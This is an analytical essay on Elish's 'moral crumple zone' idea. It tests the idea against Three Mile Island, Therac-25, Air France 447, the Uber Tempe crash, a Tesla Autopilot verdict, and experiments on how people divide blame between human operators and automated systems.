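# Madeleine Clare Elish's moral crumple zone and blame in automated systems

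## What Elish argues

A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system they had limited control over fails. The operator is the person who runs or monitors the system when it acts, such as a pilot, a safety driver in a self-driving test car, or a clinician. Madeleine Clare Elish, a cultural anthropologist, introduced the term while working at Data & Society, a research institute in New York. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that when a highly automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest operator, who often had little power to prevent the failure, while the technology keeps its reputation.

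The argument raises the factual question of whether people blame operators more than they blame designers, managers and manufacturers. It also calls for a judgement about whether that blame exceeds what the operator's control over the outcome warrants. These questions need separate answers because an operator can attract most of the blame and deserve it.

### From autopilot lawsuits to the crumple zone

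The idea grew out of a worry about driverless cars. Around 2015, a number of writers were predicting a legal crisis over who would be liable for a crash if nobody was driving. Elish and a colleague, Tim Hwang, looked for an answer in the history of the aircraft autopilot and of cruise control. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) found that as autopilots took over more of the flying, courts and regulators mostly left liability with pilots and airlines rather than shifting it to the autopilots' designers.

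In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small airplane crashed while landing in the turbulence behind a jet airliner, and the court attributed the crash largely to the pilot's decision not to use the autopilot. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), the plaintiffs argued that a crew had switched off the autopilot by accident because the switch had no guard. Their suit against Bendix, the autopilot's maker, failed because the manual had warned that this could happen. Aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that plaintiffs very rarely win against autopilot manufacturers. In one case that plaintiffs did win, against Piper Aircraft, an appeals court upheld the verdict after evidence that the autopilot had malfunctioned. But a crash usually destroys such evidence, which is a more mundane explanation for why manufacturers usually win than a cultural bias in favor of machines.

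These cases prove less about blame than the paper's title suggests. The pilot in *Klein* had control and chose not to use the automation. In *Nelson v. American Airlines*, a faulty autopilot threw the plane into a sudden maneuver and injured a passenger. The defendant was the airline, and a company paying damages doesn't show that a person absorbed the blame. The history supports the narrower claim that more automation did not, by itself, move legal responsibility toward the people who built it.

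Elish and Hwang called the operator in this position a "liability sponge", someone who absorbs legal responsibility for actions that many people and machines shared. Later in 2015 they used that phrase alongside "moral crumple zone" in an essay for general readers, Quartz's *When your self-driving car crashes*. Elish then took the idea to We Robot, a conference on law and robotics, in April 2016. Both the essay and the conference summary, University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, describe the operator as a component "intended to bear the brunt" of the penalties. The essay also claims that designers have an incentive to give drivers just enough control for a court to find them at fault. By 2019 Elish had dropped "intended" from the definition, so that it allowed for deliberate blame-shifting but did not require it.

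### The definition and its four claims

A car's crumple zone folds up in a collision, absorbing the force to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in automated systems this protection is reversed, because a human absorbs the blame for a failure and so preserves confidence in the technology.

Elish's exact wording matters. Responsibility is "misattributed to a human actor who had limited control" over the system's behavior. "Misattributed" builds the judgement into the definition, so showing that an operator got most of the blame is not enough to show a moral crumple zone. Four claims come bundled together here, and each needs its own evidence:

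1. The operator had limited control over what the system did.
2. Blame concentrates on the operator anyway, instead of spreading across everyone who shared control.
3. That concentration shields the system and its makers.
4. The cause is structural. It lies in the operator's position within the system, the rules and the press coverage, and does not depend on anyone choosing a culprit.

Any of these can be false while the others are true. For example, if a jury blames a safety driver and also bankrupts the manufacturer, blaming the driver has not protected anyone.

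The structural claim is Elish's reason for saying that a moral crumple zone is more than a scapegoat. A manager can pin an accident on an employee in a workplace with no automation at all. Elish thinks automated systems deflect responsibility in distinctive ways, so that the same job attracts the same blame whoever holds it. This is probably the hardest of the four claims to establish, because operators were blamed long before computers flew planes. Elish and Hwang describe a 1934 crash, before autopilots were widespread in airliners, in which both engines of a Lockheed Electra failed after takeoff. Federal officials gave pilot error as the probable cause because the pilot had not tried the right fuel tank, although the fuel gauge had worked badly and supervisors had never established how much fuel the airplane burned. Showing that automation adds something would require comparing such cases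 with modern ones, which Elish does not attempt.

The moral crumple zone overlaps with the ideas of a responsibility gap and a "liability sponge". A responsibility gap is a harm for which no one seems properly responsible, because control was spread over many people and machines. A moral crumple zone can form in such a gap when the wrong person is blamed, or someone is blamed too much. Elish says explicitly that the concept explains how operators come to fill gaps in accountability, not why those gaps arise. "Liability sponge" covers the legal side of the operator's position, to which "moral crumple zone" adds public blame and the claim that the technology benefits from it.

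To explain gaps in accountability, Elish relies on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 described four barriers to accountability in a computerized society. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), a group that includes Nissenbaum, restate them. "Many hands" is the difficulty of assigning responsibility for an outcome that many people helped to cause. "Bugs" refers to developers' ability to treat software errors as unavoidable. "Computer as scapegoat" means blaming the machine as if it were a moral actor, and "ownership without liability" means that companies can own software without answering for the harm it does. A moral crumple zone is one bad way of resolving the problem of many hands. The computer as scapegoat is nearly the opposite of a moral crumple zone, since people blame the machine instead of the humans involved. Both patterns surely occur, but the theory does not establish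 which is more common.

### Three Mile Island

Elish's main cases are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 and the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber test car in 2018. The nuclear accident is the clearest example of how her argument works and where it is less convincing.

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it but then jammed open. Cooling water escaped through the valve for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The operators did not realize this because a light on the panel showed that the valve's electric power had gone off, which they took to mean the valve had closed. No instrument showed whether water covered the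 reactor core, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The staff inferred it from the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates pressure in the cooling system, and that level was rising even as water escaped through the valve.

The operators then made their most important mistake, which was to cut back the emergency pumps. These had started automatically and were adding about 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators had been trained never to let the system fill completely, and it seemed about to, so they shut one pump down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Steam soon began to form in the reactor and pushed water into the pressurizer, where the rising level still suggested that the system had plenty of water. The core overheated, and more than a third of it melted. The operators had missed other clues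 too. The drain pipe below the stuck valve reached 285°F, and under one of their emergency procedures, 200°F was a sign of an open valve. But they were used to high readings there, because a valve had been leaking slightly for some time.

Elish does not deny any of these errors, but she argues that the operators "made incorrect decisions because they had incorrect information", and that other people had determined what they could see. The case that they had limited control is strong, though she overstates it in one place. She writes that no control room indicator showed the position of the valves that someone had left closed on the backup water lines, but two lights did. A maintenance tag covered one of them, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The closed valves made no significant difference to the outcome.

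The press coverage fits Elish's account fairly well. The NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A*, issued on April 5, 1979, listed six potential "human, design and mechanical failures" behind the damage. Six days later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story that spring opened by saying that operators had turned a minor accident into a major one, and mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end. Elish selected these examples, so they show that the pattern existed but not how dominant it was.

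The official inquiry fits Elish's argument less well. She quotes the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), known as the Kemeny commission, as saying the equipment was good enough that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor. She reads this as blaming people and contrasting them with technology that worked. But the commissioners had just explained that by "people-related" problems they did not mean only the shortcomings of individuals, and in the sentence after the one she quotes, they faulted the operators, the plant's management and the federal regulator.

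The commissioners called inappropriate operator action "the major factor" that turned an incident into a serious accident, but held that "operator error" did not explain the fundamental causes. They found the operators' training greatly deficient and the written procedures confusing enough to suggest the wrong action. More than 100 alarms had gone off in the first few minutes, and the operators could not silence the unimportant ones. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor system, had warned in a memo that operators elsewhere had mistakenly turned off emergency cooling and might do so again with worse results, but no new instructions followed. The commissioners attributed these failings to the utility, its suppliers and the regulator, and concluded that an accident like this one was "eventually inevitable".

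So the shield, if there was one, did not hold at the official level. Elish replies that the simpler story lasted longer than the expert one. In a 1999 television documentary, the journalist Mike Gray still told viewers that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left it alone. That is a fair point about popular memory, but it is much weaker evidence that the manufacturer or the utility escaped the consequences.

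### How blame reaches the operator

Elish describes three channels for blame, the most visible of which is early press coverage. Reporters have to explain an accident within days, while investigators take months, so the accounts available to reporters come largely from companies and officials. At Three Mile Island, the early stories drew on press releases from the plant's management, the governor's office and the regulator. An operator's mistake is also easier to explain in a headline than a badly designed display.

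Formal rules also direct blame toward the operator. Under the US aviation rule 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. Elish and Hwang read the cases as generally holding the pilot responsible whether the pilot uses the autopilot, declines to use it, or acts wrongly because it supplied bad information. Such a rule makes sense because a cockpit needs someone who can make the final decision. Elish agrees that people, not machines, should answer for accidents, but she objects to which people are blamed. "Human error" in an accident report nearly always means the operator's error, although designers and managers can make errors too.

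The remaining channel is certification. Regulators certify an autopilot as a piece of equipment. Under the guidance that Elish cites, it must leave the pilot three seconds to respond to a malfunction while climbing, cruising or descending, and one second during maneuvers and approach. The guidance is for small airplanes, and Elish and Hwang knew of no studies behind the figures. An autopilot that fails but leaves the required interval has met its standard. If an accident then results from how the pilot and autopilot interacted, no certificate covers that interaction, and no certified part has failed to meet its standard. Elish writes that "the only possible malfunction, systemically, is the human pilot".

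Those three seconds are a problem because people have difficulty suddenly taking over from automation, which researchers call the handoff problem. Skills fade when a machine does the routine flying, so the operator is out of practice when the most skill is needed. Operators can also develop automation complacency, a loss of vigilance that comes from monitoring a system that almost always works, and stop checking it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines a related problem, automation bias, as over-reliance on an automated system, even against contradictory information. An operator with this bias may check the system and still trust it over the conflicting evidence.

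Much of Elish's case depends on this research, because it separates two meanings of control: authority over a system and the ability to use that authority in time. An operator may have full authority and a working override switch but lack the practice or awareness to use them in time. People who count authority as control will think the blame fair, because the operator took the job and could have paid attention, while those who count only usable control will think it excessive, because hardly anyone stays alert for hundreds of uneventful hours. The disagreement is partly moral, so more facts about an accident will not always resolve it.

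Elish's argument also bears on the common assurance that a system is safe because it has a human in the loop, a person who must approve, monitor or be able to override what it does. Some laws now require such a person. In 2015 Tesla proposed that its cars would plan lane changes and the driver would approve them with the turn signal, so the driver would formally make the decision but do very little of the driving. Google's self-driving car project, by contrast, abandoned supervised driving because it decided it could not reasonably solve the handoff problem. Elish notes that automation has made flying much safer, and she is not arguing against automation as such.

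### Therac-25 and the limits of the idea

Elish offers a counterexample in which the nearest operator did not become the crumple zone. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, massively overdosed patients in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, as Leveson and Turner recounted in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). According to Elish, technicians who typed a series of commands quickly could trigger a software error. The machine then released radiation while its display indicated that it had not, so the technician repeated the dose. The *New York Times* blamed a "Computer Mistake" in a headline, and patients sued the manufacturer.

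Elish identifies three differences between the Therac-25 accidents and Three Mile Island. The harm from the Therac-25 came to light slowly, so investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the public heard of it. She puts the delay at nearly two years, which looks too long, since the headline she quotes dates from June 1986, about a year after the first known overdose. The technicians' only sign that anything was wrong was that patients reported pain, whereas the staff at Three Mile Island knew they had an emergency and visibly mishandled it. Finally, the Therac-25 did not work as its designers intended, while Elish says that Three Mile Island "performed as designed". That description is generous, because a valve at the plant had jammed, but the distinction is useful. Moral crumple zones are therefore likely to form when an accident is sudden and public, the operator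 had a visible chance to act, and nobody can point to a plain defect.

If that is right, the Therac-25 was the unusual case. Leveson and Turner called it "fairly unique" in involving coding errors. They wrote that most computer-related accidents come from flawed requirements, where the software does what its specification demands but the specification overlooked something. In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) added that in some later radiation accidents the operators could not see or react to error messages, and took the blame for what was really poor machine and interface design. This is her judgement after three decades of investigating accidents, and she gives no figures.

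Elish sometimes applies the term to people who are not operators. When other motorists kept rear-ending Google's test cars, the company blamed the motorists. Elish suggests that the cars may have driven more cautiously than people expected, and calls the motorists moral crumple zones. The label fits them only loosely, because they were not running or monitoring the automated system.

The article's largest limit, which Elish states outright, is that it covers cultural perceptions of blame, mainly American ones, and not legal liability. She expects these perceptions to influence formal accountability through news stories and accident reports, and worries that people who believe they are at fault will not use their legal rights. Both effects are plausible, but she does not test either against court decisions.

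## What accident investigations and courts found

Elish published her article before two of her main cases had concluded in court. A French appeals court has since convicted Airbus and Air France over Flight 447, and an Arizona court has sentenced the Uber safety driver. In a case Elish did not discuss, a Florida jury divided the fault for a fatal crash between a driver and Tesla. These decisions provide some of the evidence about legal blame that her article lacks.

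### The last minutes of Flight 447

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. *Why do blame humans when automation fails?*, a 2016 Slate article that drew on Elish's conference paper, called the crash the clearest example of a moral crumple zone. Searchers took almost two years to recover the flight recorders from a depth of about 3,900 meters. The BEA, the French accident investigation agency, used them to reconstruct the flight almost second by second.

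The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were flying at 35,000 feet. Shortly after 2:10 a.m., ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to alternate law, a mode without automatic stall protection. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the airplane up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The copilot at the controls raised the nose, and the airplane climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed while the other copilot asked him several times to descend.

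Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning began to sound continuously, and the copilot kept pulling the nose up. This lowered the airplane's measured speed so far that the computers treated the readings as invalid, and the warning stopped after 54 seconds, although the airplane was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. When the copilot finally pushed the nose down, which was the correct action, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The airplane hit the water four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

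The misleading warning was a serious design problem, but it cannot explain how the stall began. The warning was correct for its first 54 seconds. The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and all three speed displays agreed about a minute after the disconnection. The case that the pilots had limited control depends more on their preparation and the cockpit's design. One of the copilots had 6,547 flying hours, 4,479 on this type of aircraft, but Elish points out that pilots of such airplanes spend most of their time monitoring. She adds that the two control sticks gave no physical feedback, so neither copilot could feel what the other was doing. At one point, one copilot was pushing forward while the other pulled back.

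Elish reads the BEA's report as describing a combination of causes, including the airplane's feedback to the crew and the crew's training and responses. She argues that American news outlets reduced this to a story about pilots who lost "cognitive control". She cites a CNN article that mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew the probes could ice up and had begun replacing them. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the replacements had begun two days before the crash. The European aviation regulator had confirmed how severe such a failure was, but chose not to make the replacement mandatory.

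However, the press could tell this story without distorting the BEA's findings. The report's synopsis lists six events that led to the crash, and five of them are things the crew did or failed to do. Any account of the final minutes will focus on the pilots, because they were the last people who could act. The BEA's 41 safety recommendations, by contrast, went to aviation authorities and covered subjects such as certification, training and cockpit ergonomics. Readers who stopped at the list of events would have blamed the pilots and missed how much the BEA wanted others to change.

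### The trials of Airbus and Air France

The pilots had died, so prosecutors could pursue only the companies, and the charge was involuntary manslaughter. The Paris Court of Appeal's *Arrêt rendu par la cour d'appel de Paris le 21 mai 2026* (2026) sets out the chronology. Investigating judges dismissed the case in August 2019, but in May 2021 a higher panel overruled them and sent both companies to trial. The trial court acquitted them in April 2023. Prosecutors appealed, and the Court of Appeal convicted both companies on May 21, 2026, after a two-month hearing.

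The dispute was mainly about causation. A manslaughter conviction requires proof of negligence and of how it led to the deaths, as Emirates 24/7's *Corporate manslaughter?* (2026) explained before the verdict. The 2023 court accepted that the companies had made some careless errors but found "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The appeals judges held that each fault had contributed to the deaths in an indirect but certain way.

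The Paris Court of Appeal's *Les fautes retenues* lists four faults by Airbus:

- Its cockpit display did not show a general message explaining the origin of the failure in the first seconds, which would have helped the crew react correctly.
- It had not introduced a "Stall Recovery" procedure before the accident. Experts had told the court that the crew could still have saved the airplane at 35,000 feet.
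- It classed the loss of airspeed readings as "major" when it should have treated it as more serious. This kept the European regulator from ordering changes to procedures and training, and a "hazardous" rating would have allowed the grounding of the airplane.
- It failed to warn airlines properly, and its silence and delays held up decisions about training.

The judges found Air France at fault for not adequately training its crews to handle iced probes and the malfunctions that follow. They also faulted the airline for failing to learn from repeated icing incidents that its crews reported in 2008 and 2009. As a result, it did not give other pilots the information they needed.

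Airbus had argued that the pilots' errors were the sole cause of the accident and so broke the chain of causation between its own conduct and the deaths. The judges found that the case file did not support this argument. The argument is relevant to Elish's theory because it shows how blaming an operator can protect a manufacturer in court. If the pilots' errors break the chain, the company's negligence, even if proved, is no longer a cause of the deaths.

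Several of the faults the judges listed were failures to give the crew what they needed to react correctly, which implies that the crew reacted wrongly. Yet the court held Air France and Airbus "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to Daily Sabah's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026). That goes further than Elish, who argues that control was shared. In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), the French pilots' union SNPL welcomed the judgment.

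Each company was fined 225,000 euros, the maximum, which is a trivial sum for either of them. Both said they would appeal to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, so the conviction is not final. That court reviews questions of law and does not retry the facts. Airbus (2026) noted that the conviction contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the position prosecutors had taken at the first trial. The conviction took almost 17 years to reach, and for nearly all of that time the best-known official account of the crash was the BEA's, which listed the crew's mistakes.

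### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and Rafaela Vasquez was its safety driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the crash in detail in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

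The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her previous locations, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The system identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent false alarms. By then a collision was unavoidable, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to reduce the severity of a crash. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car was traveling at 39 mph when it hit her.

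The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber had disabled during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated the crash with this braking on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and it assumed in the simulation that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organization, found in a closed-course test that a standard Volvo either avoided a dummy pedestrian or slowed significantly before hitting it.

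The evidence against Vasquez was also strong. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, although Uber prohibited phone use at the wheel. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down toward where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes before the crash. Her final glance down began about six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that controlled the test system, but its data showed no such activity. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond.

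The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the "probable cause" of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. By regulation, the NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. But anyone who reads "probable cause" in the ordinary sense will conclude that Vasquez caused the crash and Uber only contributed to it.

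The NTSB's own findings make this ranking questionable. The agency called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and said that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Uber had nonetheless removed the second person from its test cars about five months before the crash. It rarely reviewed footage from the cameras pointed at its drivers, but in less than a year it had still caught 18 of them breaking its phone rule, so it knew the problem was real. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. If her lapse was typical, a test program that depended on one person's constant attention was arguably as much the cause of the crash as the lapse itself.

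The police and prosecutors focused on Vasquez early. Elish notes that within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said Uber "would likely not be at fault". In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB finished its investigation, the county attorney who reviewed the case found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. No one else faced criminal charges over the crash.

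Uber still faced some consequences. Arizona's governor suspended its testing, and the company closed its Tempe operation two months after the crash. When it resumed tests on public roads nine months after the crash, it limited them to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Elish's theory would predict that blaming the operator preserves confidence in the technology, but confidence in Uber's technology fell even though Vasquez took all of the criminal blame.

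### Benavides v. Tesla

The Tesla case began with a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S equipped with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and injuring Dillon Angulo.

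In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending there.

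The verdict fits Elish's claim that the operator takes most of the blame, but not her claim that the manufacturer is shielded. The jury blamed the driver twice as much as the manufacturer, which now owes about $243 million unless the appeal succeeds. The percentages don't show whether 67 percent was too much for a driver who had taken his eyes off the road at that speed.

Tesla's side now uses the driver's larger share of the blame to try to reduce what the company has to answer for, much like Airbus's defense in Paris. Tesla argues that driver error, not a design defect, caused the crash, as CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash* reports. Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the punitive award has no legal basis because such damages exist to punish wrongdoing and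 the jury found the driver "primarily responsible". That conclusion does not follow from the jury's finding alone, because a company can behave badly enough to deserve punishment while causing less than half of the harm.

### When the operator really did make a mistake

The operator made a serious error in all three accidents, and Elish does not dispute this. She writes that the Air France pilots "had sufficient information to react" but were "systemically disempowered" from acting on it. She argues that such errors do not justify all the blame the operators received, because a narrow focus on them hides the role of the designers, managers and regulators who shaped the situation.

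This is logically right, but it doesn't establish how much blame would be fair. One way to judge that is by what the operator would have had to do differently and how hard it would have been. The Air France copilots had to diagnose a rare failure at night, amid multiple alarms, without adequate training for it. Even here the evidence is mixed. Other Air France crews had encountered iced probes in 2008 and 2009 and survived to report it, so recovery was evidently possible, but the airline also failed to use those reports as a warning.

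Vasquez only had to watch the road, a much simpler task than the Flight 447 pilots faced. She had no misleading instruments, and she broke a rule she knew. Her phone use therefore makes the Uber crash a weaker example than Flight 447 of an operator with limited control. The best argument for her is automation complacency, but that explains a wandering mind better than it explains watching a television show. McGee's case is similar, since he chose to reach for his phone.

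The Uber crash is a stronger example than Flight 447 of blame concentrating on one person. The French pilots lost their reputations but could not stand trial, and the companies eventually did. In Arizona, prosecutors could have charged both the company and the driver, Vasquez, but charged only her. She may well have deserved her conviction, which was for a fairly minor offense with no prison term. It is more troubling that no one at Uber faced criminal charges for disabling the emergency braking, removing the second operator and leaving the camera footage unwatched. Blaming Uber more would not have required blaming Vasquez less, because criminal law does not divide fault into percentages that must add up to 100, as a civil jury does.

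### The trouble with famous accidents

Cases like these are good evidence of who blamed whom and when. The police chief in Tempe cleared the company within days, while the judges in Paris took almost 17 years to blame the companies. The cases also show how parties use an operator's error in court, which would be hard to learn otherwise.

These cases cannot show how often operators become moral crumple zones. Elish chose famous accidents, all of which fit her idea except the Therac-25, which she included as a counterexample. That leaves out less well-known accidents, such as the 37 other crashes and incidents that Uber's test cars had in automated mode in the 18 months before Herzberg's death, according to the company's records. In most of them another vehicle hit the Uber car, but in one the operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and struck a parked car. Nobody has studied whom people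 blamed for that crash. Estimating how often operators take the blame would require a sample of accidents chosen without regard to who was blamed, including the many that never reach the news or a court.

Famous accidents could make moral crumple zones look more or less common than they are. Reporters may prefer stories that blame the person at the controls, which would make the pattern look more common. But famous accidents also attract long investigations and determined families. Flight 447 had five phases of searching at sea and two criminal trials, and without them the companies would probably never have been convicted. After a minor accident, the first explanation may be the only one anyone offers.

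## Experiments on whom people blame

People learn about accidents like these along with police statements, headlines and lawyers' arguments, so their reactions cannot show whom they would blame without those influences. Vignette experiments come closer to showing this by having participants read a short invented case and rate who is to blame. The experimenters can change one detail, such as whether a person or a machine made the mistake, and keep everything else the same.

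### Blaming the human or the machine

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, described cases in which a car killed a pedestrian while two drivers shared control. The main driver steered, and the second driver watched and could step in. Either could be a human or a machine. In some cases the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian, so only the second driver made a mistake. In others the main driver failed to swerve and the second driver failed to step in, so both made mistakes. Participants rated each driver from 0 to 100 on blame and, in most of the studies, on how much that driver had caused the death.

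When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, with no reliable difference between human and machine drivers. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more, seemingly because they were lenient toward the machine. In the first study, they gave a machine driver 57 points of blame when a human was monitoring it and 68 when another machine was, although it did the same thing in both cases. This difference is fairly direct evidence for Elish's claim that the operator shields the technology, at least in people's ratings.

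The size of the gap varied a lot across the five studies:

| Study | Participants judging shared control | Material | Extra points for the human when both erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short vignettes | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short vignettes | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Dilemmas (hit one pedestrian or five) | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Mock newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, nationally representative | Mock newspaper articles | 2.6 |

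The last two studies used the same kind of article, but the gap shrank from 10.7 points to 2.6 in the nationally representative sample. That small gap was still statistically significant, and it is probably the best of the five estimates of what Americans in general think.

In 2021 a team led by Peng Liu at Tianjin University reported what looks like the opposite result in a study of hypothetical crashes of semi-autonomous cars. According to Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*, participants blamed the automation and its manufacturer more when the automation caused the crash than when a human driver did. They also thought the victim should get more compensation when the automation was the cause. Liu's team calls this "blame attribution asymmetry" and suggests that crashes caused by automation provoke stronger negative feelings.

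These results conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different comparisons. Liu's team compared two crashes with one culprit each, while Awad's team, for its main result, compared two culprits in the same crash. People can judge a machine harshly when it fails alone and still blame the human more when both fail. Awad has co-written papers with both findings. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), Franklin, Awad and Lagnado had 198 people read six stories about a lone driver's mistake, and participants blamed machine drivers more than human ones. *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?* (2024) adds that people assigned high blame to parties such as the car company when the vehicle was autonomous and there was no human driver to blame, but not when a human was driving.

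Awad's and Liu's results still partly conflict. If Liu's result were general, the machine should have attracted extra blame when only one of Awad's two drivers made a mistake, but it did not. The choice of story may explain part of the difference. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, participants blamed autonomous vehicles more than human drivers in five of six accidents that were identical except for the driver. The result sharply reversed in the sixth, and a follow-up experiment traced the reversal to how well a human driver could have foreseen the incident.

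Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no general tendency to blame humans more than machines, or machines more than humans. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm. The three studies, with 628 participants in all, covered driving, medicine and military decisions in which the human and the machine acted independently, with neither supervising the other. In the third study, the more participants blamed one, the less they blamed the other, regardless of which was human.

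The tendency to blame the human more may depend on the human and the machine working together. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, tested teamwork directly in four studies with 302, 602, 296 and 601 participants. In the story, a two-member team at a bank had made a harmful mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants, and nothing showed which member was at fault. Participants held a human member more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human, by 7 to 14 points out of 100. In one comparison, the ratings were 65.6 with an AI teammate and 51.4 with a human one. The effect also appeared when participants imagined being the human member themselves, even though people usually prefer to shift blame away from themselves.

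The human's job stayed the same in this comparison and only the partner changed, so it tests whether automation itself adds to the operator's blame, which Elish's cases could not do. The researchers found that participants saw the AI as having less autonomy (less freedom to act otherwise), and that this helped explain the shift in blame. They did not preregister the studies, and every scenario involved bank loans, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

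### When the operator could not have prevented the harm

Blaming the human more would be fair if the human had more control. A 2022 experiment from Delft University of Technology tested whether people consider control when they assign blame. Its 250 participants read about a partially automated car that had driven without trouble for a long time, then suddenly asked its driver to take over and crashed when the driver failed to. Depending on the version, the driver had been attentive, distracted for seconds or distracted for minutes. Some of the distracted drivers were using the car's entertainment system, and others had let their minds wander.

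The participants understood part of the handoff problem. They rated distracted drivers about 31 points lower on awareness than attentive drivers, and they thought less aware drivers were less able to take control. But a driver's perceived ability had no detectable effect on how much responsibility participants assigned to that driver. In the researchers' statistical model, the driver received about 65 points more responsibility than the vehicle and 56 more than the manufacturer. Distracted drivers received only about 10 points more than attentive ones.

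The researchers see a mismatch between blame and control, arguing that people should not hold a driver more responsible than the driver was able to control the outcome. This argument is less convincing when the driver chose to use the entertainment system. Someone who drives drunk is also less able to avoid a crash, and nobody thinks this is an excuse. Many participants reasoned in a similar way, saying that the driver had agreed to supervise the car and should have known it could fail. This reasoning is much weaker for a wandering mind, which nobody chooses, yet participants blamed the daydreaming driver about as much as the one using the entertainment system. Whether the driver chose the distraction matters a good deal in judging Rafaela Vasquez.

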